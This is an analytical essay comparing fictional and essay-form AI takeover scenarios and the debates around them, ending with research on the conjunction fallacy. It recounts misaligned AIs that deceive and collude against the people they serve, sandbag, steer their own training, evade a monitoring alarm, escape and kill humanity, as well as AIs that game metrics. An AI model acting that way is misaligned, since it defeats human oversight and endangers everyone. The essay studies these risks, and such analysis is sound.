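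China could still prevent this outcome. In February 2028 Safer-3 describes three options to the President, including a compromise with China. He prefers to try to win outright, even though China is already hinting at nuclear war. DeepCent can't slow down without falling further behind, so it has chosen a quick alignment method that seemed promising but didn't work. In July its misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their strength, and Safer-4 gets most of them. There is no war because DeepCent-2 cares nothing about the country it is supposed to represent and prefers a safe minority share to a fight.

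Within the story, people keep control only if somebody stops Agent-4 in time, and the vote is their best chance to do it. But the vote is far from sufficient. Agent-4's lies also have to be exposed, the model with readable reasoning has to work, the rival companies have to cooperate, the new training method has to succeed, the committee has to resist temptation, and DeepCent-2 has to be willing to make a deal. Even if each of these were likely, all of them happening would be much less likely.

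The result of a failure would depend on what failed. If Agent-4 had kept its answers consistent, or the training method had failed, an AI takeover would probably still have happened, a few months later. If a committee member had seized power, people would have survived under a dictator. If DeepCent-2 had refused to bargain, war would have been the most likely result, with the American side better placed to win.

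The vote also matters only because Agent-4 is misaligned. AI 2027 says in a footnote that, judging by its authors' conversations with staff, most leading AI companies are aiming for something like the race ending, but expect it to go well because they think their AIs will be aligned. If OpenBrain's training had aligned Agent-4, a vote to continue might have led to much the same world as the slowdown ending, only sooner.

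### What both endings share

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| American AI | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-4, aligned |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Treaty designed by AIs | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Who controls the American AI | Nobody; the humans in charge only appear to | The Oversight Committee |

A member of the public in 2028 would have trouble telling which ending they were living in. In both, the economy grows extraordinarily fast, new medicines arrive every week, and AIs in government handle unemployment so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. In both, officials consult a superintelligence whose safety they can't check for themselves. People therefore can't judge from prosperity and good advice whether the AI is on their side, since a patient misaligned AI would provide both.

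The treaties in both endings also work the same way. Each country gradually replaces its AI chips with new ones that can run only the jointly designed AI, under international monitoring. Neither side has to trust the other, because a country that breaks the agreement when 30% of its chips have been replaced has to fight those machines as well as its opponent. Hidden data centres matter less as the replacement proceeds, because the new AI has a duty to find them. In both endings the public version of the treaty conceals a private bargain, but in the slowdown ending Safer-4 tells the White House about it, while DeepCent-2 gives China's leaders only the public version.

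Very few minds decide what happens after that. A footnote in *AI 2027* borrows C. S. Lewis's word "Conditioners" for those with the power to shape all later generations. In the race ending they are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart, and in the slowdown ending they are the members of the Oversight Committee. The committee doesn't yet have a plan for the future, whereas Agent-4 plans to do research indefinitely.

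AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee will keep its power. Members who want democracy could warn Congress or the press, and a divided committee couldn't use the AIs for one faction. But other members may be ambitious, or may fear what superintelligent investigators would find in their past, and the AI could show them a way to stay in charge at almost no risk. AI 2027 predicts that the struggle will be over by the end of 2028, even if outsiders can't tell who won. The better ending may therefore depend on a few more votes in the committee, and the scenario doesn't say how those votes go.

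This ending may also contain a takeover, by the definition that makes the Omega Team's plan one. In 2030 China's AIs sabotage the government's attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup brings down the Communist Party. Elections follow, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls. The misaligned DeepCent-2 has secured its share of space. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, sums up the choice as annihilation for everybody or utopia "from the US perspective".

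### Is the slowdown too lucky, and the takeover too easy?

The LessWrong critic who objected to OpenBrain's large lead also considers the slowdown ending wildly optimistic and the race ending the only realistic one. The critic argues that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would expect a committee to consider shutting it down, and would have prepared by escaping or by arranging for something to happen if it went offline. Political leaders are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better supervision rather than a different kind of AI. A country that went back to weaker models would also soon fall behind one that didn't.

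AI 2027 concedes much of this. It describes the slowdown as a best guess at how humanity could "muddle through" with luck and hard work, says that it makes optimistic technical assumptions, and doesn't recommend it as a plan. It still holds that Agent-4 would have more to lose than to gain by escaping, but lists reasons why it might try anyway, such as that making its successor loyal could prove too difficult. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story that departs from the original at this shutdown.

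Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. A longer pause required more cooperation between governments than they could make believable. This is more worrying than the critic's complaint, because it shows how much the happy ending depends on the assumption that people can solve alignment in one winter. It doesn't prove that a slower good outcome is impossible, and a team less convinced of the rivalry with China might have managed to write one.

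Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the race ending makes takeover too easy for the AI. He accepts most of the plot for the sake of argument but questions whether Consensus-1 could kill everyone so cleanly. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters to protect against disease. He also imagines a wearable device that makes and injects medicine as soon as its owner is infected. He thinks people should have their own AIs, running locally and loyal to them. He concedes that his arguments are stronger if AI develops more slowly than in the scenario.

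In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a real attack would probably be messier, and said the team had kept the scene short and simple. But in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to a person. The second-strongest AI is also misaligned and has joined the strongest, so any filters or medical devices would come from AIs that had a reason to make them badly. Kokotajlo invited Buterin to write his own version of the plot, predicting that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defences before Agent-5 can interfere.

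To fill that gap, Tom Davidson suggested in the discussion that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on the suspicion. He pointed out that many people would like AI companies to limit their own power, but when the companies ignore the best proposals for doing so, no consensus forms that they have a hidden motive. He accepted that the test might work if the whole company distrusted its AI, but in the race ending it doesn't.

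They also disagreed about how far behind a friendly AI could be and still protect people. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too much, because the leading AI would find a method of attack that the other hadn't thought of. Davidson replied that six months matter little when both sides need years to build things. The plot supports Davidson, since Agent-5 needs two years to build its robots, and a loyal rival could have spent those years on defences. But such a rival has to exist and stay independent, which Davidson took as a reason not to combine all AI development in one project. In the slowdown ending, the President combines it to stay ahead of China.

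## Do other researchers' takeover stories need a decisive moment?

In the stories by Tegmark, Gwern and the *AI 2027* team, one project gets ahead of the others, and most of the plot follows from its lead. Five other works from 2019 to 2025 help show whether a takeover needs such a leader. In two of them, one by Joshua Clymer and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a single AI prepares in secret and then strikes. The other three, by Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, and a group led by Jan Kulveit, are essays and papers in which people lose control to many systems at once. They have a plot but hardly any characters.

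### U3 and Sable

Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. He called it his worst nightmare and said it wasn't a prediction. In the story, an AI named U3 becomes misaligned while a company named OpenEye is training it. U3 secretly takes control of the company's computers and spreads to machines elsewhere. It then provokes a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons. A small number of people survive in habitats that U3 maintains.

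U3 could probably have taken over without the war, though it is the most dramatic event. An AI with copies in many places could wait for a crisis it hadn't caused, or gain power by giving good advice, as Agent-5 does. U3's control of OpenEye's computers would be harder to replace. Once U3 has that control, the people who could switch it off have to rely on machines it has tampered with to learn what it is doing. The point of no return therefore probably comes inside one company, well before the war. By the time governments are fighting, U3 is the only effective actor left.

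Yudkowsky and Soares tell their story in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A company called Galvanic gives its new AI, Sable, a large set of mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The video channel AI in Context quotes many of the plot's details in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling. Sable thinks in lists of 16,384 numbers and produces a hundred lists a second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, or 1.15 trillion lists in total. If each list were worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 16,000 years to get through them.

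Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards against escape, all tested on earlier AIs. During the run, however, Sable finds so many new ways of thinking that its thoughts come to resemble another language, and the safeguard that should raise an alarm doesn't. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention. It solves a few other problems, and chooses its thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model the company is making. Sable also builds obedient versions of itself that are each brilliant in a single field, including one in biomedicine. It then releases a laboratory-made disease, which The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls a "mega-cancer", and humanity dies out.

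Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers not to rely on details such as the silent alarm, which looks like the decisive moment because Galvanic might have stopped the run if it had sounded. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they explain that Sable has many options and that the story follows one of them arbitrarily. They say ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would have been more convincing, but they had no room for them. They also write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9.

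In AI in Context's 40-minute video retelling of the story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has no long-term memory, reasons in words, and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over all the chips. The plot still works, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough. The video also simplifies some events, such as the pandemic, which comes in several waves in the book. But none of the main changes that AI in Context lists gives Galvanic a working alarm or a rival with an equally capable AI. On the book's website, the authors say they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly because they find that realistic. Hanson would object to that assumption first, before any of Sable's actions.

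If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the ending requires a misaligned AI far more capable than people, but it doesn't matter which company builds it. Stopping Galvanic would only leave someone else to build it, so they want governments to stop everyone, and propose strict monitoring of AI chips. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, replies that details matter because slightly different takeover stories call for different research and policies. The alarm is a good example. If Sable would have escaped anyway, a better alarm would have helped Galvanic little. But if the escape depended on the alarm's failure, better alarms might do more good than a treaty.

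The story can't settle this, because Sable has so many options only if it is as capable as the authors assume. They acknowledge this and rely on the arguments in the first part of the book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another critical response, calls those arguments vague and too dependent on parables.

### Christiano's slow failure and sudden failure

Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) because he thought the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong. The essay has two parts, one describing a gradual failure and the other a sudden one.

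The gradual part begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which work. It can't use trial and error to learn how to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether it has succeeded. AI therefore makes people much better at increasing profits or reducing reported crime, but helps them less with what those numbers are supposed to represent.

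Suppose a city uses AI to reduce complaints about crime. At first the AI prevents crimes. As it gets better, it also lowers the number by hiding police failures and discouraging complaints. Officials notice and choose a better measure, but the AI eventually finds a way around that one too. Christiano expects such repairs to work for some time. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they leave the repairs to AIs that also learn by trial and error and pursue some measurable goal. Much the same happens in companies, investment and law-making, until human intentions have little effect on where society is going.

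Removing any one police force or company from this plot would not change the ending. The plot has no jump in AI capabilities or open attack, and Christiano thinks there may never be a definite point when people agree that things have gone wrong.

In the sudden part, some of the AIs want influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence would also score well, because doing its job is the best way to be given more to do. If developers then favour AIs that seem honest, such an AI has a reason to seem honest. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce AIs like this, but thinks it could happen by default. For years these AIs provide useful services. Occasionally one misbehaves badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but nobody can tell how great the overall danger is.

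The point of no return comes when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. From then on, AIs that want influence have more to gain from a collapse than from cooperation. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail, the disruption makes others fail, and frightened people make the disruption worse. The particular shock hardly matters, since another would come sooner or later, but the ending does require society to depend on systems that might all fail at once.

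This danger is hard to see. In an invented example, a country runs on 1,000 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, about ten fail every month, and engineers get plenty of practice at repairing them. If they all share one weakness, most months pass without a failure, but each month there is a 1% chance that they all fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second, the chance of a total failure within ten years is 70%. Christiano adds that people who are good at preventing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act.

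He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of systems.

Christiano expects that if takeoff is fast, the problems in both parts would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. This is close to what happens in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain rewards answers that only seem honest and uses AIs to watch other AIs. The sudden and gradual plots can therefore have the same causes. The public lives with the early failures for years in the gradual plot, but only a few hundred employees could have noticed them in the sudden one.

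### Critch changes who does what

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tells one story several times with the roles changed. In the first version, competing companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, programs and robots have replaced nearly all of these companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

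These companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. They also sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they have done any harm. By the time everybody is certain that the companies are working against human survival, their facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people can't live without what they make. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

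In the second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries then grow rich by relaxing their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either copy them or lose importance. The ending is the same in each version. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may take the lead, and someone who wanders off will soon rejoin the group. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can even be easier than keeping one person away.

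Critch had thus already applied the removal test to his own plot and found that it depends on the pressure to produce more than competitors. But he changed only the details he thought unimportant. He didn't write a version in which the companies compete just as hard but people keep control, for example through shareholder demands or heavy government taxes on the companies. So readers can see that competition is necessary to the story, but not that it would be enough.

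A fourth version takes about two years. Automated organisations that earn a new digital currency make deals with nearly every large company within 150 days. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation. Early in the second year they persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, with the help of armed drones that visit some of the leaders. They then build factories that each build five more factories a day. With enough materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. Three of the organisations divide the Earth between them to avoid a war. The drone visits are the closest that any of Critch's production web stories comes to an open strike, and they appear only in this fast version.

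### When economy, state and culture no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and a version appeared as a position paper at a machine learning conference that year. They argue that people influence large institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions can't function without people and so have to take some account of them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

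The process begins in the economy. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work, people lose wages and their part in business decisions. A government that depended on taxing those wages can tax AI-run companies instead. It no longer needs its citizens to be productive or to serve as officials and soldiers, so it has less reason to listen to them. Some countries with large oil revenues already have a similar relationship with their citizens. Meanwhile, AIs produce more of what people read and watch, and the ideas that spread need not be good for people. Those who might want to reverse the economic change then have less money, less political power and a less reliable picture of what is happening.

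In this account, institutions keep competing and growing while serving people less and less. No AI has to lie or want power. The story may not be a takeover in the sense used for the other stories, because nobody needs to end up in control.

### Is there a hidden point of no return?

| Story | Capability jump | Deciding choice | Point of no return | Open strike | What the ending requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
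| Clymer | During U3's training | OpenEye keeps using U3 | U3 controls the company's computers | War and biological weapons | U3's secret control of those computers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sable's sixteen-hour run | Galvanic trains Sable | Probably Sable's escape | Engineered disease | A misaligned AI far more capable than people |
| Christiano, gradual part | None | None | Spread over years | None | AIs that pursue measurable goals throughout society |
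| Christiano, sudden part | None | AIs stop cooperating | Society can't recover from many failures at once | Cascade of failures | Dependence on systems that could fail together |
| Critch, slow versions | None | None | The companies are too entrenched to shut down | None | Competition to produce more |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | None | Spread over years | None | Institutions that no longer need people |

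The gradual plots must all have a point of no return, because if people could change course at the beginning and can't at the end, there was a last time when they could. But nothing special has to happen then. Suppose a man borrows a little more every month until he can't repay his debts. There is a first month in which he can't be saved, but skipping that month's loan would only delay his bankruptcy by a few weeks, because it was his habit of borrowing that ruined him.

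Kulveit's plot, the slow versions of Critch's plot, and the gradual part of Christiano's all work this way. One of the alternative openings that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for their book is similar. In it, AI spreads through the economy, people patch its faults, and things mostly go well until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other", when the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together. People could live through that Tuesday without noticing anything.

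The sudden part of Christiano's story differs because the AIs stop behaving well once a collapse would be permanent, so crossing that threshold helps cause the disaster. This plot comes closer than the other gradual ones to having a decisive moment, although nobody chooses when it comes and the date depends on thousands of earlier decisions to automate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes such an event in its general definition of gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". That definition fits Christiano's cascade well, but the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't need a trigger.

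### Why does nobody stop?

In the stories of U3 and Sable, people fail to stop the AI because they don't know what it is doing. In the gradual stories, many people know that something is wrong. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks most would aim at the wrong things. Some states might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether life was getting worse, since they would be getting richer. In Critch's third version, citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

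Few actors can change the ending here, but not because one AI has outwitted everybody, as in the stories about one AI. Each company or country that stops is replaced by one that doesn't, so none of them can change the ending alone, although enough of them together could. The Omega Team's rise is also gradual, but a single group directs it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this passivity hard to believe. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues together with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He argues that both include feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs may organise, and governments may change sides. People also react to what they expect, just as customers who fear a bank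 will fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. He therefore thinks the approach of very advanced AI might cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

This is a fair criticism of a plot in which society merely drifts. It is less effective against Christiano and Critch, who include opposition and explain why it might fail. Jedlička also says that his historical comparisons don't show how people will react to AI. His argument makes the gradual endings less certain but not much less dangerous, because conflict could either interrupt the process or make it worse. A government facing unrest or a hostile neighbour has more reason to automate its police and army.

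### Would people with loyal AIs let it happen?

The main objection to gradual accounts is that people would have AIs of their own to warn them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised it in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*. Suppose developers learn to make an AI do what its user wants, at little extra cost. Shareholders, board members and politicians could then ask their AIs whether a planned change would leave them powerless, and choose something else if it would. Greenblatt stresses that this doesn't require cooperation, because each person would be protecting their own power. He worries more that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else.

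Christiano had made a similar objection to Critch's story. A company that served its shareholders could automate just as fully as its rivals and still give its shareholders the proceeds, so he asked when it would stop doing that. Critch answered that the board would gradually give up its meetings with the automated chief executive because they slowed the company down. Every board would prefer all companies to be more careful, but a company that was careful alone would fall behind.

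How convincing this is depends on how much being careful sets a company back. If a company that consults people falls 2% further behind its rivals each year, it takes about 34 years to shrink to half their relative size, which leaves plenty of time for a law or an agreement. At 20% a year, it takes about three. One of the paper's authors made the same point in reply to Greenblatt, saying that people might be fine if coordination requires little sacrifice, but if it requires a lot, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors confirms that they don't expect even perfectly loyal personal AIs to solve every problem of this kind.

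Another author doubted that powerful people are as free as Greenblatt supposes. He argued that prime ministers and chief executives already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them, and that companies don't train today's AIs to be loyal to individual users. He imagined an AI that tells its user that only a major reform of government can save people's influence, then says it isn't allowed to help with anything so destabilising and offers advice on mental health instead.

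Good advice might also fail because too few people want it. A commenter gave the example of American officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic. If half of them had asked an AI how to avoid banning tests, and the other half how to follow the rules exactly and avoid embarrassment, the tests might still have been banned. This is a problem for anything that needs wide agreement, such as a treaty against reckless automation, but less of one for Greenblatt's claim, since people who took the advice could still protect their own wealth and influence.

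Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose wishes the AIs follow. Greenblatt accepted that it would be dangerous for every AI to serve only the mission of some organisation. But he expects powerful people to insist on AIs that work for them personally, while the paper predicts that institutions will get most of the AIs.

Other readers wanted to see how the paper's ending could come about. One asked for a simple story, with every step plausible, in which AIs with values that no human shares end up settling the stars while the last people starve. He couldn't see how shareholders would lose their money, or why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everybody was starving while the country built gold statues for its AI gods. One of the paper's authors replied with a short sketch. In it, a government starts using an AI slightly more capable than people, and officials disagree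 about whether it should care more about world peace or the national interest. The AI gets a confused mixture of instructions, which rival factions keep trying to rewrite. It ends up devoted to the growth of one part of the power structure, and everyone else permanently loses influence. The sketch shows how most people could lose their power without anyone planning it. But the factions' leaders still have some power, and the author doesn't explain how they would lose it.

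## Why do these authors write towards one moment?

The essays by Christiano, Critch and Kulveit's group show that a takeover plot doesn't need a decisive moment, but Tegmark, Gwern and the *AI 2027* team wrote plots in which a launch, an escape or a vote stands out. They may expect a real takeover to have such a moment. A story is also easier to tell with one big scene, and people tend to overestimate how likely a detailed chain of events is, which could affect authors as well as readers.

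### A short lead and very few meetings

The argument from fast takeoff is that when AI speeds up AI research, a company's lead in technology can grow even if its lead in months stays the same. If a company works at three times the ordinary speed, a rival two months behind it is six months of ordinary research behind. At 50 times the ordinary speed, which OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, the same two months equal more than eight years of ordinary research. If eight years of research make the leader's AI far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design, a rival that seemed close can no longer compete.

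The same speed gives people fewer chances to make decisions. A committee that meets once a month would meet 120 times during ten years of ordinary progress. If AI made that progress 50 times faster, the committee would meet two or three times, and a parliament might not pass a single law. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that if the AI does what its makers want, this leaves power with a double-digit number of technology magnates and American officials.

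In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that people who hold this view combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. A decisive moment depends mainly on the speed. If AIs needed 30 years to take over most AI research and surpass people at nearly everything, the committee could meet monthly and have 360 chances to decide what to do.

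### The case for many corrections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have decades to adapt to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that a new method can arrive suddenly, but that building products with it and getting people and organisations to use them are slow. Electricity had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much from it. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers couldn't safely expand their tests on real roads any faster.

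Slow adoption gives many people a chance to notice a fault. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it already had part of the answer during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover dangerous goals in AI in much the same way. If a robot robbed a shop because its owner wanted paperclips quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a company. An AI that only pretends to behave is harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that the long chain from an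 AI's abilities to its effects on society gives people "many points of leverage".

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team replied that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that hospitals are among the most cautious. Their scenario only needs AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and already use their newest models in their own work.

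This reply is strong for the first half of the plot. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy an AI, not when they develop it, but OpenBrain puts Agent-4 to work in its own data centres, so no customer has to buy it. The reply is weaker for the second half, when Agent-5 needs officials to trust it and robots to replace human industry. The AI Futures Project concedes that factories are harder to change than offices, but expects AI to help overcome the obstacles. The two sides hardly engage on military AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their essay, saying it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis.

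Neither side expects everything to change in an instant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a "singular, discontinuous moment". The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but adds that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". A belief in fast takeoff can therefore explain why a plot contains few decisions, but not why its ending depends on just one of them.

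In November 2025, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues from both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best humans can, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years. They disagree about how AI could get there. The *AI 2027* camp thinks AIs could do it by automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think AIs would also need a long period of trial and error in the outside world. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had already admitted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

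Newer evidence supports both sides. The joint essay predicted that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to discover new science by themselves. But the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes a description of an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Mathematics is a favourable case for fast takeoff because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment or a customer. AI research is less favourable because its experiments take time and expensive computing.

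Smith also reports a guess by METR, an independent AI evaluator, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. But he also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress has sped up but that each further step takes more resources, probably because new ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that AI can't yet design its successor without people.

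For these plots, the most useful measurement would be how much AI improves between one opportunity to intervene and the next. If it improves only a little each time, people will have many chances to correct their mistakes, even if AI eventually becomes as capable as *AI 2027* predicts.

### What fits into a story or around a table

Some features of *AI 2027* have little to do with its authors' beliefs about takeoff. Its authors say they invented a single leading company to avoid singling out a real one. As a result, one company and the government make most of the important choices on the American side. The authors also wanted to be as concrete as possible, "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures".

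Branches also take up a lot of space, because each choice between two options doubles the number of endings. If each ending needs 4,000 words, one choice requires 8,000 words, three in a row require 32,000, and ten require over four million. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compared the scenario to a "choose your own adventure", but readers of *AI 2027* choose only once, rather than repeatedly as in those books. The theft of Agent-2 or the President's refusal of China's offer might also have changed the outcome, but the authors wrote an alternative only for the committee's vote. The vote therefore looks more decisive than it might if the other events had branches too.

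Branching there was also convenient because the team had already finished the race ending. An earlier branch, such as one where a theft fails, would have meant rewriting much more of the story.

The tabletop exercises may have influenced the plot in a similar way, because every player needs decisions to make. Nobody can play the thousands of automated systems in Christiano's essay, or the slow loss of wages that drives Kulveit's, but the Oversight Committee's ten voting members would fit around the table. That may be a coincidence, but people who have often watched a dozen players decide the fate of the world might well imagine the real decision as a meeting.

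A detailed plot is also hard to revise. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. They kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change", much as they kept OpenBrain's large lead, so readers can't assume the authors still believed every part of the plot when they published it.

Storytelling can't explain everything, though. Bostrom expected a fast takeoff and described it with hardly any characters, but his sequence still turns on the point at which the AI outdoes its programmers. Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which goes through the years one at a time, much as *AI 2027* does. It stops before AI transforms AI research, and no single event in it decides the rest. The same author thus wrote a plot without a decisive moment when he was describing a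 period in which he didn't expect one. (He didn't have Alexander to make it livelier, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

A slow takeover told with characters would be a better test, but Christiano, Critch and Kulveit's group didn't write one, perhaps because such a story is too hard to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The *AI 2027* team has pressed them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and they refuse because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures. They think this kind of scenario makes sense only to people who expect superintelligence soon. So people who expect many chances for correction have little reason to write a story about them.

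### Linda, Poland and a murder with a motive

Two things can't both happen more often than either of them happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how easily people forget this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They told 142 students about Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When they asked another group which of the two they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller.

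Another of their experiments was closer to fiction. In it, 171 students read about John P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of several things a police investigation might find. For about half of them, one possibility was that he had killed an employee. For the others, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 50% of the second. But a killing with that motive is less likely than a killing for any reason, since he might also have killed for revenge or in self-defence.

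Tversky and Kahneman then tested predictions about 1983. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about a flood. That July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about diplomacy and oil. Each person saw either the outcome alone or the outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means).

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
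|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The forecasters thus considered an invasion followed by a break in relations over three times as likely as a break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first think about how likely the break would be if Russia did invade, and that this high figure raises their estimate for the two events together.

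A more charitable explanation is that a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might have learned something from the question and sensibly raised their estimate. This doesn't explain the answers about Linda, because those students saw both options side by side. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when the questions are about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach but not for his attempt to dismiss the original findings. The takeover stories use the form that Gigerenzer thinks misleads people, because they describe one future rather than frequencies across 100 possible futures.

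Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Istanbul result in *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn readers about futurists who add impressive details to their predictions. He and his co-author later asked readers not to rely on the details of their story about Sable.

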